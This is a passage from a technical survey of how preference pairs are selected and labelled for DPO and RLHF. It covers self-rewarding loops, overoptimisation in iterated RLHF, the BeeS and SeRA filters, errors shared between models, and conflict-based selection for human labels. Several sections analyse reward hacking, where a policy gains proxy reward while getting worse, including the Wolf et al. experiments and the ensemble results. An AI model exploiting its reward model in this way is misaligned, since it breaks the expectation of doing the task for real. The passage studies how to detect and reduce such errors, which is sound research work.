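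The weaker model deteriorated when it labelled its own pairs, while the stronger one barely changed. The external reward model benefited from the benchmarks' training labels, so the comparison is tilted in its favour. Wang and colleagues suggest that bias accumulated in the rewards, but unstable rankings may explain part of the decline. In their test, successive versions of Llama-3 ranked the same responses and disagreed about the order of a pair slightly more often than they agreed, so many labels must have been close to arbitrary.

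Their remedy gives less weight to the labels when the current and previous versions of the model disagree. It raised the final averages to 50.5% for Llama-2 and 83.4% for Llama-3. This should work well against unstable labels, but a systematic error shared by both versions would pass the check. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), which also has the policy label its own responses, addresses one such error by adding a length correction to the implicit reward.

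Self-labelling can also work well. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a model graded its own answers using a written prompt, and both its answers and its grading improved over several rounds, though according to the paper the gains are likely to level off. Wang and colleagues think this kind of grading may work only for larger models. One advantage of this grading is that the grades can differ from the implicit rewards, and those differences can help detect errors.

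*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the influence of a poor initial model fades exponentially over rounds of self-rewarding, but the guarantee is about consistency rather than correctness. The reward is the log-probability the model assigns to its own response, and the model counts as failing when it gives its most likely response a probability of one half or less. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40% of the time. With β at 1, each ideal update squares the odds, so the wrong answer's share rises to 69%, then 84%, then 96%, which is a success by the paper's standard.

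### When people label each round

Fresh human labels can correct a reward model because they cover the responses that its errors have encouraged. If the policy starts writing too many lists, more of the next round's pairs will compare a list with a paragraph, and people can mark the paragraph as better where it is. Timing matters because few pairs compare the two formats once nearly all responses are lists. If a share p of responses are lists, and each pair contains two independent responses, then 2p(1 − p) of the pairs compare a list with a paragraph. That is 9.5% when lists make up 5% of responses, 50% when they make up half, 2% when they make up 99%, and none when every response is a list.

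Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated this kind of loop. Overoptimisation occurs when a policy keeps gaining reward from its reward model while its answers get worse by the standard the reward model is supposed to represent. A seven-billion-parameter "gold" reward model stood in for people. In each of four rounds, it labelled the latest policy's responses to 1,000 instructions. The researchers trained a much smaller reward model on those labels, then used reinforcement learning to train a policy against the smaller model. They compared several ways of carrying data, reward models and policies from one round to the next.

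| What carries over | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Latest round only, a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or all data | Using all data worked best |
| Reward models | Latest only, an ensemble, or averaged parameters | Little difference for the smallest reward models |
| Starting policy | Latest, partway between the last round's start and end, or the original | The original was most robust |

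The reward model's scores moved closer to the gold model's over the rounds, though the gains slowed after about three rounds and some overoptimisation remained after four. With only one round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved far from its starting point, but after four rounds it stayed positive at the same distance. Keeping all the data also gave the reward model up to four times as many pairs, which Wolf and colleagues consider the likely reason it worked. Older pairs may also help by preserving contrasts that the latest policy no longer produces.

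Better labels did not always fix a policy that had already overoptimised. When every round continued from the latest policy, the policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Starting each round partway back towards the original policy led to steady improvement on average but did not fix the worst runs. Restarting from the original policy avoided the problem, as it did in Roe and colleagues' experiments, but it also discards useful progress.

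The gold model is a more reliable labeler than people, because its labels are correct by definition, whereas human annotators may share the reward model's bias. In about 50,000 human comparisons that Zhang, Xiong and colleagues examined, 39% of preferred responses contained a list, compared with 32% of the others. Some of that difference may reflect a real benefit of lists, but labels from the same people would not correct the part that is bias.

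Fresh labels also help only with the pairs that annotators see. If pairs are selected by gap, annotators will rarely see ones that expose a mistake the policy already shares. The loop could then collect human labels in every round without correcting that mistake.

### Separating repetition from selection

Most of this evidence concerns repeated training and not selection by gap.

| Study | Label source | How pairs were chosen | Tracked over the rounds |
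|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Fixed ArmoRM | M_AP for half of the pairs | Benchmark scores |
| Zhang, Xiong and colleagues | Fixed, deliberately biased reward model | Best and worst of five responses | Use of bold text and lists |
| Wang and colleagues | The policy itself | Best and worst of five responses | Benchmark scores and ranking accuracy |
| Roe and colleagues | Latest model always preferred | No selection | Trait scores |
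| Wolf and colleagues | Gold reward model | No selection | Reward model scores against gold scores |

Of the studies discussed here, only the one by Huang and colleagues used a score that combines both margins, and it didn't measure reward model error. The studies that did track errors or biases didn't compare pairs with large gaps to random pairs. Choosing the best and worst of several responses favours large explicit margins, but the researchers did this in all of their DPO runs, so it can't explain why more rounds led to more bias.

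In the earlier worked example, list pairs make up about 26% of the tenth of pairs with the largest gaps when the policy has none of the reward model's bias. That share falls to about 15% once the policy has learned half of the bias and to 10%, the same as under random selection, once it has learned all of it. This suggests that selection by gap would teach the bias sooner than random selection, even if both loops eventually led to the same faulty target. Developers who monitored the selected set would see the excess of lists disappear and could easily conclude that the loop had corrected the problem.

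Researchers could test this by running the same loop twice, once on the pairs with the largest gaps and once on the same number of random pairs. In every round, people would need to label a random sample from each selected set so that researchers could compare a falling gap with the reward model's actual error rate.

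## Checking selected pairs against other models and human annotators

A large gap shows that the policy and the reward model disagree about a pair, but not which one is wrong. To find out, developers can check the pair against other models or human annotators. Other models are cheap enough to run on every pair, but they often make the same mistakes as the reward model. Human annotators cost more, so developers have to choose which pairs to show them. The pairs with the largest gaps are a good choice because many of their labels are wrong, which also makes them risky to train on.

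### Combining two margins into one probability

BeeS, the selection method in *Less is More*, keeps pairs whose labels have support from both an external reward model and a small policy. To get implicit margins cheaply, developers first train a small language model with DPO on a random sample of the pairs (2,000 in the experiments) and compare its probabilities before and after training. They then turn each margin m into a rough probability that the label is right,

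p(m) = (m − L) / (U − L),

where margins below L count as L and margins above U count as U. In the experiments, L was −2 and U lay near the top of each margin's range, so that only a few outliers exceeded it. With p_e from the explicit margin and p_i from the implicit one, the combined probability is

p_e · p_i / (p_e · p_i + (1 − p_e) · (1 − p_i)).

Suppose U is 8 for both margins, the reward model's margin is 6 in favour of the labelled response, and the small policy's margin is 0. Then p_e is 8/10, p_i is 2/10 and the combined probability is 0.5. The policy's margin of 0 counts against the label because a margin of 3 corresponds to the neutral probability of 0.5 on this scale. The table compares BeeS with the two gap scores on five invented pairs.

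| Explicit margin | Implicit margin | M₊ | M_AP | BeeS probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.84 |
| 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0.50 |
| 6 | −1 | 7 | 5 | 0.31 |
| 6 | −3 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| 7.8 | 0 | 7.8 | 7.8 | 0.92 |

M₊ and BeeS rank the first four pairs in opposite orders. BeeS gives a probability of zero to the pair that the policy contradicts most strongly and, unlike M_AP, ranks agreement above indifference. But the last row shows that a pair with one low margin can still be selected. An explicit margin close to U gives a p_e near 1, which outweighs an indifferent policy, so BeeS can still select a pair that the reward model gets wrong with high confidence.

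### Why noisy labels shrink margins

*Less is More* also offers a theoretical reason to prefer large margins. Take pairs with a true margin of 2, where the better response should win 88% of the time. Suppose the labeler misjudges the margin by +2 in half of the pairs and by −2 in the other half. The effective margins are then 4 and 0, so the better response wins 98% and 50% of the time, or 74% on average. Fitting a reward model to these labels would give a margin of only about 1.05. The errors average zero, but reducing the margin lowers the win rate by more than an equal increase raises it. The paper calls this parameter shrinkage.

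Selecting pairs by large margins has the opposite effect, because it keeps more of the pairs with positive errors. If only pairs with an error of +2 remain, the better response wins 98% of the time and the fitted margin is 4, twice the true one. The paper suggests that this inflation could offset the shrinkage, but nothing in its argument makes the two cancel exactly. If the model can rank every remaining pair correctly, training can keep lowering the loss by scaling up all the margins. The paper therefore describes regularisation or early stopping as essential.

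The argument assumes that the errors are unrelated to the responses' features, so it doesn't cover systematic errors. If a reward model overrates bulleted lists by 2 points, selecting large margins favours pairs in which the list won. The inflation then raises the reward for lists in particular, and there is no shrinkage of that size for it to offset.

### How well BeeS works

The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama-3-8B policies trained on 6,000 pairs, about 10% of the data, or on all the pairs. One dataset is UltraFeedback with its original responses. The other uses the UltraFeedback prompts, but a Llama model wrote the responses and PairRM labelled them.

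| Training pairs | Base, original | Instruct, original | Base, Llama responses | Instruct, Llama responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 10% | 12.3% | 22.7% | 11.6% | 31.5% |
| Largest explicit margins | 16.6% | 26.3% | 21.1% | 35.1% |
| Largest implicit margins | 19.3% | 29.7% | 18.9% | 33.7% |
| BeeS | 19.5% | 30.0% | 21.7% | 36.4% |
| All pairs | 17.3% | 28.6% | 19.9% | 32.3% |

The paper reports gains of 3 to 8 points over training on all pairs across several Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. The gains vary more on the length-controlled measure, at 1.4 to 4.1 points in the table, 8.0 for a Mistral model with seven billion parameters, and 0.2 for a Qwen model with 14 billion. The better of the two single margins came within 0.2 to 1.3 points of BeeS each time. These last differences are too small to interpret, because each experiment ran only once and a 20% win rate measured on 805 questions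 has a standard error of about 1.4 points.

A clearer advantage of combining the margins is that developers don't need to know in advance which one will work. On the TL;DR summary dataset, a small Llama policy trained on the 2,000 pairs with the largest implicit margins won 31% of comparisons, against 47% for random pairs and 83% for BeeS. On HH-RLHF, the pairs with the largest explicit margins did slightly worse than random pairs (82% against 84%), while BeeS reached 90%.

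On HH-RLHF, training on the pairs whose human labels the reward model disagreed with most gave a win rate of 70%, while training on those the small policy disagreed with most gave 32%. On this dataset, then, disagreement from the small policy was a better sign that a pair would harm training than disagreement from a leading reward model. On the other two datasets, training on either kind of pair gave poor results.

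BeeS also helped when training was repeated over three rounds. Keeping 5,000 of 20,000 new pairs in each round raised the final length-controlled win rate from 29.0% to 32.3% for the base model and from 44.5% to 48.5% for the instruction-tuned one. BeeS trains its small model only in the first round, so that model's margins can't drift towards the reward model's in later rounds. This could make the small model a better check than the current policy, although its margins may already contain errors from the first set of labels.

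### When two sources share an error

The formula for combining probabilities assumes conditional independence, which means that once we know which response is better, one margin should give no further information about the other. If two sources each give a label a probability of 0.8, the formula returns 0.94. But if the second source copies the first, the correct probability is still 0.8.

The explicit and implicit margins in *Less is More* had almost no correlation on any of its four datasets, so one is unlikely to be a copy of the other, but they could still share a bias on a small part of the data. If lists appear in 10% of pairs and both models overrate them, the correlation over the whole dataset barely changes. But both margins are wrong in the same direction on those pairs, and BeeS treats the second as confirmation of the first.

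M₊ therefore tends to select mistakes that only the reward model makes, while BeeS filters out many of those and keeps the ones the policy shares. In the earlier example where the policy shared 110 of the reward model's 150 mistakes, the two models agreed on 870 of 1,000 pairs, and 13% of those labels were wrong, compared with 4% when the models' errors were independent.

Choosing a second model from a different family may not help much. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested how often two models accept the same false claim, using 15 open-weight models from five families. With one kind of probe of the models' activations, pairing models across families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another kind of probe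 it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. This share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, partly because some models were more accurate. An accurate checker from the same family can therefore be better than a less accurate one from another.

Even these moderate correlations reduce the number of mistakes a checker catches. If a reward model mislabels 150 of 1,000 pairs and a checker is 80% accurate, the checker will disagree with 120 of the wrong labels when their errors are independent. That number falls to about 83 at a correlation of 0.26 and about 69 at 0.36.

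Gorbett and colleagues also propose a check that needs no correct labels. They ask each model about two claims of which exactly one is true, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. With a correction for the models' tendency to answer yes, these contradictions accounted for 30% to 78% of the shared errors in text answers. In the rest, both models accepted the false claim and at least one rejected the true one.

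Developers could adapt this check to a language model judge by showing it each pair in both orders. If the judge chooses whichever response appears first both times, its choices are inconsistent. The check is useless for an ordinary reward model, which scores each response separately. Swapping the responses only reverses the sign of the margin, so the check would not reveal that a reward model overrates lists, for example.

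### Filtering by the policy's own margin

BeeS needs an external reward model, but some methods use only the policy. In *SeRA*, Ko, Dingliwal and colleagues (2025) train a policy once on all the pairs, then keep the 70% with the largest signed implicit margins for the next round. They fill the remaining 30% with new pairs made from the responses the policy's implicit reward ranks highest and lowest. The method drops original pairs whose labels conflict with the policy's implicit reward, which M₊ would rank near the top.

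This works well against random errors. When Ko and colleagues reversed 20% or 40% of UltraFeedback's labels, their method beat several others designed for noisy labels on most of the benchmarks, and its lead over ordinary DPO was much larger than on the original data. The filter also reduced one systematic error. A policy trained on the filtered pairs gave rewards that depended less on response length than policies trained on all pairs or on pairs selected using GPT-4's scores. Compared with repeated DPO on all the pairs, filtering alone raised the win rate from 63.0% to 65.4% on HH-RLHF and from 59.6% to 61.0% on TL;DR.

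A policy that judges its own training data may also reinforce its own biases. To reduce this risk, Ko and colleagues average the implicit rewards from the latest two rounds, with a weight of 0.7 on the newer one. Averaging can remove a bias that appeared in only one round, but not one present in both. Other policies may not provide an independent check either. Three policies trained on the same data, but built on different base models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters, chose sets that shared at least 91% of their pairs. Random sets of the same size would share about 70%.

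*RMO* (Ru, Huang and Zhang, 2026) also uses the change in a pair's margin during training. It drops a pair if its margin is negative under the original policy and falls further after a copy of that policy trains on the whole dataset. Training should raise the margin of a correctly labelled but difficult pair at least a little, so a falling margin suggests that the label conflicts with the rest of the data. The method also randomly removes some of the remaining pairs whose margins are still close to zero after this training. The full method, which also changes the training batches and the loss, raised length-controlled win rates by an average of 3.4 points.

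The same reasoning can backfire when the error is systematic. Suppose most labels in a collection wrongly favour lists and a minority correctly favour paragraphs. Training on all of them raises the margins of the wrong labels and lowers those of the correct ones. The filter would then delete some of the few labels that could have corrected the bias.

### Averaging several reward models

Developers can also score each response with several reward models and average the scores. Errors specific to one model then partly cancel, and disagreement between the models is a warning sign. But *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that the scores alone can't reveal an error that all the models share. Suppose three reward models all score a list 2 points above a paragraph. The list may be better by 2 points, or the two responses may be equally good and all three models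 may overrate lists by 2 points. The scores are the same in both cases, so only evidence from outside the ensemble can show which is true.

For errors with equal variance and an average correlation of ρ, J models reduce the variance of the average error as much as

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent models would. This number of effective votes is never more than 1/ρ when ρ is positive, however many models the developers add. Researchers have found it to be small in practice:

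- Afrin and Shihab estimated that four reward models were worth about 1.5 independent ones.
- *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine language model judges provided 2.2 to 2.5 effective votes on three datasets. The best single judge was about as good as the whole panel on one dataset and clearly better on the other two.
- *SynthAVE* (2026), which checks labels for online shopping data, counted 2.6 effective votes from 21 combinations of model and prompt. The average correlation was 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them. Here the panel did beat every individual judge.

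Ensembles are still useful within these limits. Afrin and Shihab had reward models choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. An ensemble of five picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than its members did on average, and it overestimated the quality of the chosen answer by less. More elaborate ways of weighting the five models were not clearly better than a plain average. The small model that wrote the answers solved only about 3% of the problems, so the test is weak evidence about stronger policies.

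### Asking people about the conflicts

New human labels correct more mistakes on pairs with large gaps, because the reward model is wrong more often there. In the first worked example of disagreement, the reward model was wrong on 41% of the pairs where it disagreed with the policy and on 15% of all pairs. A hundred careful human labels would therefore correct about 41 mistakes if used on disagreements, but about 15 if used on random pairs. Training the policy on the reward model's own labels for those 100 disagreements would instead teach it about 41 mistakes.

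In *Targeting Misalignment*, Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025) build a method on this idea. For each prompt x, the policy writes N responses. The researchers then compare each response's reward with the probability that the policy gives it:

PACS(x, y) = | (r(x, y) − μ_r) / σ_r − (log π(y | x) − μ_π) / σ_π |.

In the first fraction, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the reward over the N responses. In the second, they are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability over the same responses. PACS stands for proxy-policy alignment conflict score, where the proxy is the reward model. A response whose reward is 1.5 standard deviations above average and whose log-probability is 1 standard deviation below average scores 2.5.

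Before the absolute value is taken, the difference between two responses' scores is a standardised version of the gap, but without a reference model or a correction for length. Longer responses usually have lower total log-probabilities, so a reward model that likes long answers will often appear to conflict with the policy. That could help people catch a length bias, but they will also receive long answers that deserve their high rewards.

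The second measure, which the paper calls the Kendall-Tau distance, compares how the two models rank the N responses. It is the number of response pairs they order the same way minus the number they order differently, divided by the total number of pairs. Despite the name, 1 means perfect agreement and −1 means a complete reversal. Eight responses form 28 pairs, so agreement on 10 gives (10 − 18)/28 = −0.29.

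The selection algorithm works as follows:

1. Keep the prompts whose Kendall-Tau value is below a threshold.
2. Of these, select the prompts whose average PACS exceeds a second threshold, δ, with all their responses. If there are more than the labelling budget allows, take those with the highest averages.
3. Have people label the selected responses and train the reward model further on the new labels.
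4. Train the policy with the corrected reward model on all the prompts, and repeat if any budget remains.

Standardisation makes a high δ quite hard to exceed. The average PACS for a prompt can exceed 1.6 only if the correlation between rewards and log-probabilities is below −0.28, so the two models must tend to rank the responses in opposite orders. For the average to exceed 1.4, the correlation only needs to be below 0.02.

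Liu, Khajavi and colleagues give two possible reasons for a conflict between two models. One model may have learned something that the other hasn't, in which case training would help, or neither may have learned enough to judge the response. The researchers recommend sending both kinds of conflict to people because the scores can't distinguish them.

### Results for safety and helpfulness

The main experiments used a policy based on Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, and a reward model based on the smaller Pythia-1B. For safety, the policy learned from examples in seven of a dataset's 19 harm categories and the reward model from examples in eight, with one category in common. For helpfulness, each learned from 30% of HH-RLHF, and the two portions overlapped slightly.

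Stronger "gold" reward models stood in for annotators and scored the final policies. The researchers compared conflict selection with choosing the same number of responses at random, and with two methods that used no new labels. One was PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with the original reward model. The other was RSO, which filters the policy's responses by that model's scores. The table gives the average gold rewards.

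| Method | Safety (lower is better) | Helpfulness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, original reward model | 3.92 | −2.32 |
| RSO | 2.84 | −1.02 |
| Random selection, lowest δ | 2.27 | 0.22 |
| Random selection, middle δ | 2.29 | 0.51 |
| Random selection, highest δ | −0.64 | 1.03 |
| Conflict selection, lowest δ | 1.59 | 2.33 |
| Conflict selection, middle δ | 1.60 | 2.31 |
| Conflict selection, highest δ | −2.90 | 3.36 |

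(The thresholds were 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6 for safety and 1, 1.2 and 1.5 for helpfulness. Random selection has no threshold of its own, but δ determines how many responses it draws.)

Conflict selection beat random selection at every threshold on both tasks. The result doesn't depend on using one model as both annotator and judge, because labels from GPT-4o led to similar gold rewards, including −3.53 for safety and 3.31 for helpfulness at the highest thresholds.

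The random baseline's improvement is harder to explain. A higher δ selects fewer responses, so the random runs at the highest threshold had the fewest new labels. Yet on safety, random selection improved by 2.93 points from the middle threshold to the highest, which is more than the 2.26-point gap between random and conflict selection at the highest threshold. Further training on too many labels may have harmed the small reward model, or results may vary widely between runs. Either way, targeting accounts for only about a third of the improvement on safety from 3.92 to −2.90. On helpfulness it accounts for about two fifths, and the advantage over random selection is steadier, between 1.8 and 2.3 points.

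The set-up also favours conflict selection. Because the two models had learned mostly different categories, each could often detect what the other had missed. A policy that has already trained on the reward model's labels would disagree with the reward model less often. The experiments in the table also ran for a single round with no limit on labels, so they don't test how the method would allocate a small number of labels, which is its intended use. No people took part, so the labels weren't affected by the fatigue and disagreement of real annotators.

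Policies with less conflict afterwards were not always better. On safety, the average PACS against the gold reward model was 0.0003 for the policy from the lowest threshold and 0.16 for the policy from the highest, but the lowest-threshold policy's responses were much less safe.

### Other ways to choose pairs for people

*Uncertainty and Influence Aware Reward Model Refinement* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2025) takes the half of the policy's responses on which an ensemble of three versions of a reward model disagrees most, then keeps the half of these that most influenced the policy's training. In most experiments, GPT-4 rescored the selected quarter. On a sample, its scores matched those of human labellers 84% to 90% of the time.

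The policy retrained with the smaller of two reward models received average scores of 0.83 for helpfulness and 0.80 for harmlessness from a larger reward model, compared with 0.69 and 0.61 when a random quarter was relabelled. However, the refined reward model did not improve on a benchmark's reasoning questions, and Sun and colleagues suspect that the selected set contained few reasoning examples. All three versions shared a base model, so the method can also miss errors that come from that model. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which selection by ensemble disagreement did no better than random selection.

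Xu and colleagues use a reward model to rank a language model's labels by how well they agree with the reward model's scores. People correct the labels that agree least, and the next reward model is trained on the corrected pairs and the pairs whose labels agree most. The cycle then repeats. The method's weakness is that nobody checks the labels that agree most. If the language model consistently favours lists, the reward model learns to score lists higher, so the labels favouring lists agree strongly with its scores and are not checked.

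Another approach, which Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) recommend in *Reviving The Classics*, is to collect human labels for varied pairs with moderate reward differences. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the information in a comparison grows with the squared difference between the responses' features and with P(1 − P), where P is the chance that the first response wins. Labels on nearly identical responses add little information because the features hardly differ, and labels on one-sided pairs add little because the winner is predictable. If the responses differ in only one feature, the information is greatest at a reward difference of about 2.4, where the better response wins 92% of the time.

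That calculation assumes the reward model's current margins are roughly correct. ArmoRM's margin of 6.2 for the wrong answer about Zulu soldiers gives P(1 − P) = 0.002, so this approach would rarely select the pair for human labeling, even though a correct label would be very useful. Choosing pairs with moderate margins suits a reward model that needs more precision, but choosing pairs with large conflicts is better for finding confident mistakes.

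Developers can also choose the overall mix of human and model labels. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) describes HyPER, a 2025 method that predicts how good a reward model each possible division would produce and chooses the best. HyPER's experiments covered reward models and choosing the best of several responses, but not policies trained by DPO or reinforcement learning. The 2026 paper's own method divides a limited number of human labels among groups with different preferences, then trains a policy by DPO on those labels and on model labels for the remaining pairs.

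### Hard pairs and shared errors

Pairs on which models conflict may be difficult for people too. Suppose that the reward model is wrong on 41% of the selected pairs and a person is wrong on 30%. Having the person relabel these pairs would then reduce the errors by only about a quarter. Taking the majority of three independent annotators would lower the human error rate from 30% to about 22%, at three times the cost, but would not remove a bias that the annotators share. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that preference training usually assumes human labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, and examines how far annotators meet this assumption. Developers who rely on human corrections need to check this assumption on the conflicting pairs in particular, since annotators may be much more accurate on easy pairs.

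Conflict selection also can't find mistakes that the policy and the reward model share. In the example with 110 shared mistakes, annotators labelling all 130 disagreements would find 40 reward model errors, none of them shared. If they labelled 130 random pairs instead, they would find only about 20 errors, but about 14 of these would be shared. Labelling 100 disagreements and 30 random pairs would find about 35 errors, about three of them shared.

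Developers can use a few known mistakes of this kind to find many more. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people carefully verify a set of preference pairs, and developers test the reward model on them. The developers then search a large unverified collection for pairs that resemble the ones the reward model got wrong, and send these to language models or people for labelling. If the verified set shows that the reward model overrates lists, this search can find other list pairs even where the policy has the same bias and the gap is close to zero. In a later stage without human labelling, a second reward model, trained only on the human-verified pairs, helps to check the remaining labels. This second model can still learn the annotators' biases, but not biases from the language models' labels.
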